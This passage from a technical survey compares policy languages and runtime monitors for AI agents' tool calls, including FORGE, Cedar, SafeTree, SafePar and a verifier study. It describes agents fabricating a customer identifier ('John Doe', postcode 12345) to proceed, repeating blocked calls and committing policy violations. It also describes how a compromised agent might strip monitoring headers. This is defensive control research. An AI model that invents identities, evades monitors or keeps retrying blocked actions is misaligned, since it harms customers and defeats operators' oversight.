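| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

These gains depend on language models as well as on the logic. Claude Opus 5 wrote the formulas, and compliance dropped when weaker models wrote them. Another model has to turn the user's request and free-text tool results into labels, and a wrong label can lead to a wrong verdict.

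### Datalog over event graphs: FORGE

Temporal order doesn't show which earlier events influenced a call. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, track this influence with FORGE, a system they first circulated as PCAS. Its policies are in Datalog, a language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. In the example below, `:-` means "if":

```
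tainted(e)  :-  untrusted(e).
tainted(e)  :-  depends(e,f), tainted(f).
deny(a)     :-  send(a), tainted(a), secret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Two similar rules define `secret`. The last rule blocks an email to an outsider if untrusted text and confidential data may both have influenced the email.

MSO can express this policy too, with the same technique that defined `above`:

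```
tainted(a) := ∀X( ( ∀e(untrusted(e) → e ∈ X)
                  ∧ ∀e∀f((depends(e,f) ∧ f ∈ X) → e ∈ X) ) → a ∈ X )
```

An event can depend on several others, so events form a graph rather than a tree. Such graphs can contain grids, so, as with comparisons of data values, no algorithm can decide in general whether any event graph satisfies a given MSO formula. Palumbo and colleagues list contradictions and redundant rules among the faults that engineers can look for before deployment, but acknowledge that these analyses are not always complete for recursive Datalog policies. Evaluating a policy during a run is much easier, because it always terminates in time polynomial in the number of facts.

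For a single agent, the graph may add little. FORGE assumes that each message from a model depends on everything in its context. If the context keeps the whole history, any untrusted or secret input affects every later call. A finite automaton with four states can then enforce the policy above, because it needs only two bits of memory, one for each kind of input. The graph becomes useful when several agents have different contexts.

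FORGE's median time to authorise a call is under a millisecond. Palumbo and colleagues also tested it on AgentDojo, using a GPT-4o agent with a simple existing defence that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. A policy based on the origin of each argument reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy, which blocked consequential calls whenever the context contained untrusted text, reduced attack success to 0.6% and task completion to 33.2%.

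### Cedar: strong analysis of single requests

Cedar, Amazon's policy language, evaluates one request at a time and keeps no record of earlier ones. A rule can refer to who is acting, what they want to do, what it would affect, and other facts the application supplies. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of actions to future work.

An application can work around this by keeping a history and passing the relevant facts with each request. In Mondl and colleagues' replay of medical-record runs, the two rules that blocked actions most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before changing a record. Both rules concern earlier events, so enforcing them correctly depends on application code that Cedar's analysis does not cover.

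For single requests, however, Cedar supports the kind of advance checking that makes weak MSO attractive. Its designers left out loops and recursion so that a program could translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver. The solver can then check whether a new policy permits any request that the old one denied. This check covers all possible requests, including those with text and numbers from unbounded ranges.

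An engineer could combine Cedar with weak MSO by using Cedar to classify each call by its arguments, for example as a payment below or above $500, and adding the result as a label in the plan's tree. A weak MSO formula could then constrain how the labelled calls combine.

### SafeTree: policies over trees of calls

The closest working system to weak MSO policies for delegated calls is *SafeTree*, which Karuna Grewal, Brighten Godfrey and Justin Hsu designed for cloud software. Many web applications consist of microservices, small programs that call each other over a network. Engineers usually control these calls with rules about pairs of services, such as whether A may call B. *SafeTree* supports rules that depend on the whole tree of calls a request sets off.

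Their main example is a hospital application. When a doctor orders a test, the `Test` service must call `De-identify` to remove personal details before it calls `Lab` to send the record to an outside laboratory. A rule about the pair `Test` and `Lab` cannot express this condition.

A SafeTree policy names the services at which it applies and then constrains the calls below them in one of four ways. Here r and s are regular expressions over service names, and p and q are smaller policies:

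| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Call sequence r | The calls, in the order they start, match r |
| Match r, then every path s | Some path from the top matches r, and every path from there down to a leaf matches s |
| Match r, then every child p | Some path matches r, and every call made directly from its end satisfies p |
| Match r, then some children p, q | Some path matches r, and its end makes one call that satisfies p and a later one that satisfies q |

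These forms can also forbid a data vault from calling any other service, or require every medical test that `Test` requests to lead to a call to `Payment`.

The first version of the hospital policy uses the last form, with `De-identify` as p and `Lab` as q. It has a gap, because it also accepts a `Test` that calls `Lab`, `De-identify` and `Lab` in that order, so that the first record leaves with the patient's name on it. A second policy closes the gap by requiring a single call to `Lab`, after `De-identify`. In weak MSO, an engineer could allow several calls and still protect each one:

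```
∀x∀y( (test(x) ∧ child(x,y) ∧ lab(y)) → ∃z( deidentify(z) ∧ earlier(z,y) ) )
```

Here `child` refers to the tree of calls, and `earlier(z,y)` means that the same service called z before y. An inclusion check between this formula and the first policy would find the gap automatically.

SafeTree compiles each policy into a visibly pushdown automaton, with a service's request as the opening bracket and its response as the closing one. Language inclusion is decidable for these automata, so engineers could compare SafeTree policies before deployment. The evaluation covers only run-time monitoring.

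The automaton runs in the services' proxies, small programs that handle each service's network traffic, so no central program has to observe the whole tree. When a request arrives, the proxy reads the automaton's current state from a header, stores the stack symbol locally and updates the header. When the service responds, the proxy retrieves the symbol and updates the state again. Only the state travels between services, and for the policies tested it fits in six bits.

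Grewal, Godfrey and Hsu tested 12 combinations of policy and application on a single computer. The automata had 6 to 38 states, and monitoring added 0.2 to 1.1 milliseconds per request. In artificial call trees with 3 to 1,365 nodes, the delay grew linearly, by an average of 0.082 milliseconds per call. One monitor added 0.28 milliseconds, and four copies of it added 0.68. The prototype only logs violations, and only once the tree is complete, though for some policies it could be extended to block calls earlier. It also ignores the calls' arguments.

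### Parallel calls and agents that call other agents

SafeTree requires a service to wait for each call to return before it continues. *SafePar* (Grewal, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. In one example, deleting a production database requires a log entry and then at least two approvals from reviewers who work in parallel. Events from different reviews can reach the monitor in any order, which should not affect the verdict. SafePar's automaton therefore splits into one copy per branch and combines the results when all branches finish. The paper reports delays on the order of milliseconds.

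Weak MSO could express the same rule on a finished tree by requiring two different `review` nodes that each have an `approve` below them. The definition of `before` would have to ignore the order of branches under a parallel node, as it did for the two arms of a choice.

Much of this would carry over to an agent that delegates tasks to other agents. The calls again form a tree, and a monitor could pass a few bits along with each task. FORGE's evaluation includes a system of agents that research drug side effects, in which an agent must obtain approval within its own session before it queries a government database. Approval from an earlier session doesn't count. On a call tree, this means that the query and an earlier approval must lie below the same agent node. FORGE reduced the number of unauthorised queries in 15 runs from 40 to none, and all 15 answers were correct both with and without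 it.

Two of SafeTree's assumptions are less likely to hold for agents. The first is that services copy the header from incoming to outgoing requests. An agent under an attacker's influence might drop or change the header, so the software around the agent would have to copy it. The second is that services influence each other only through calls. Agents can also influence each other in other ways, for instance through shared memory or files. A call tree doesn't show that influence, whereas FORGE's graph can if the system records it.

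### The languages side by side

The table includes the policy engine Sapien and the command monitor Tether. "Decidable" means that an algorithm always gives the right answer, given enough time and memory.

| System | Order, nesting and data | Before deployment | At run time | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak MSO | order and nesting; data only from a finite list | implication and contradiction decidable for all trees | an automaton checks plans or guides a decoder | parsers for programs and web pages, but no agents |
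| AgentLTL | order; comparison of data | undecidable in general | blocks calls, and checks some rules only at the end | seven models on synthetic tasks |
| MENTOR | order; conditions on arguments | solves a game for the rules about order | blocks calls and suggests the next step | compliance with company manuals |
| FORGE | dependencies between events; comparison of data | finds some faults, but not all | blocks calls | attacks, customer service and multi-agent research |
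| Cedar | data in a single request | implication and contradiction decidable for single requests | allows or denies each request | replayed medical-record runs |
| SafeTree | order and nesting of calls; no arguments | implication decidable | logs violations | delay in two web applications |
| Sapien | order; comparison of data | undecidable in general | blocks calls under a policy written for each task | attacks and ordinary tasks on two benchmarks |
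| Tether | order and flow of data between files | seeks a proof or counterexample, but may find neither | runs each command in isolation, then keeps or discards its effects | attacks by coding agents |

Weak MSO is distinctive because it handles unlimited nesting and still lets engineers get complete answers about a policy in advance. For an agent that makes single calls and never delegates, they can get similar answers from temporal logic, which has a more readable notation. If the main danger is that data reaches the wrong recipient, FORGE or Sapien covers more of the problem, although engineers can verify less beforehand.

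### The verifier tax

None of these languages ensures that an agent will complete its task after a policy blocks a call. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mentioned at the start, studied this problem in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A verifier stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but the share of tasks done safely and correctly mostly stayed below 5%.

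The experiments used two open models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters. Before each call, a verifier could reject the agent's proposal and explain why, and the agent could then revise it. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with the company's policy in its prompt. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went through anyway, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of the conversations with a verifier.

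| Model and tasks | Safe and correct, no verifier | Safe and correct, with verifier | Correct, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 5.5% |

Rates of safe completion were just as low or lower without the verifier, so blocking did not cause the low rates. The verifier clearly increased token use, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

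The 94% interception rate, which applies to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, probably leaves out many of the violations that the final audit counted. About 97% of the retail tasks that this model completed with the verifier still involved a violation. If each attempted violation independently had a 6% chance of getting through, reaching 97% would take nearly 60 attempts per conversation, but a conversation had at most 15 turns with three proposals each, or 45 proposals in total.

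Most of the retail violations involved invented identifiers. In one conversation, the user hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and continued. Rules about order alone would not catch this, because the agent performed the identification step before changing the account. The policy has to compare the identifier with what the user or an earlier tool provided. AgentLTL and FORGE can make such comparisons, but with weak MSO the application would first have to label each identifier as known or invented.

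Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low, their lowest grade. They cite two other benchmarks with a similar gap between completing tasks and completing them safely, but neither repeats the experiment. The best agent on one benchmark completed fewer than 40% of tasks while respecting every safety constraint. An agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably on the other.

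In contrast, enforcement with FORGE raised task success on a newer version of the same customer-service benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as agents, the average rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved the most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The better results could come from using much stronger models than the two Sah and colleagues tested or from FORGE's deterministic checks, and it isn't clear which matters more. FORGE's losses on AgentDojo show that enforcement can still lower task success when a policy blocks actions that the task needs.

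Whatever the policy language, forbidding a call doesn't show the agent a permitted way to reach its goal. Sah and colleagues found that agents rarely recovered after a rejection, and Anand and colleagues observed agents repeating blocked calls when they received no guidance. An automaton can supply some of this guidance, because the search that tests for emptiness also constructs a permitted tree. If an agent has written `read;` and still needs to send an email, the search can return `ask(send)` as a continuation that meets the running constraint.
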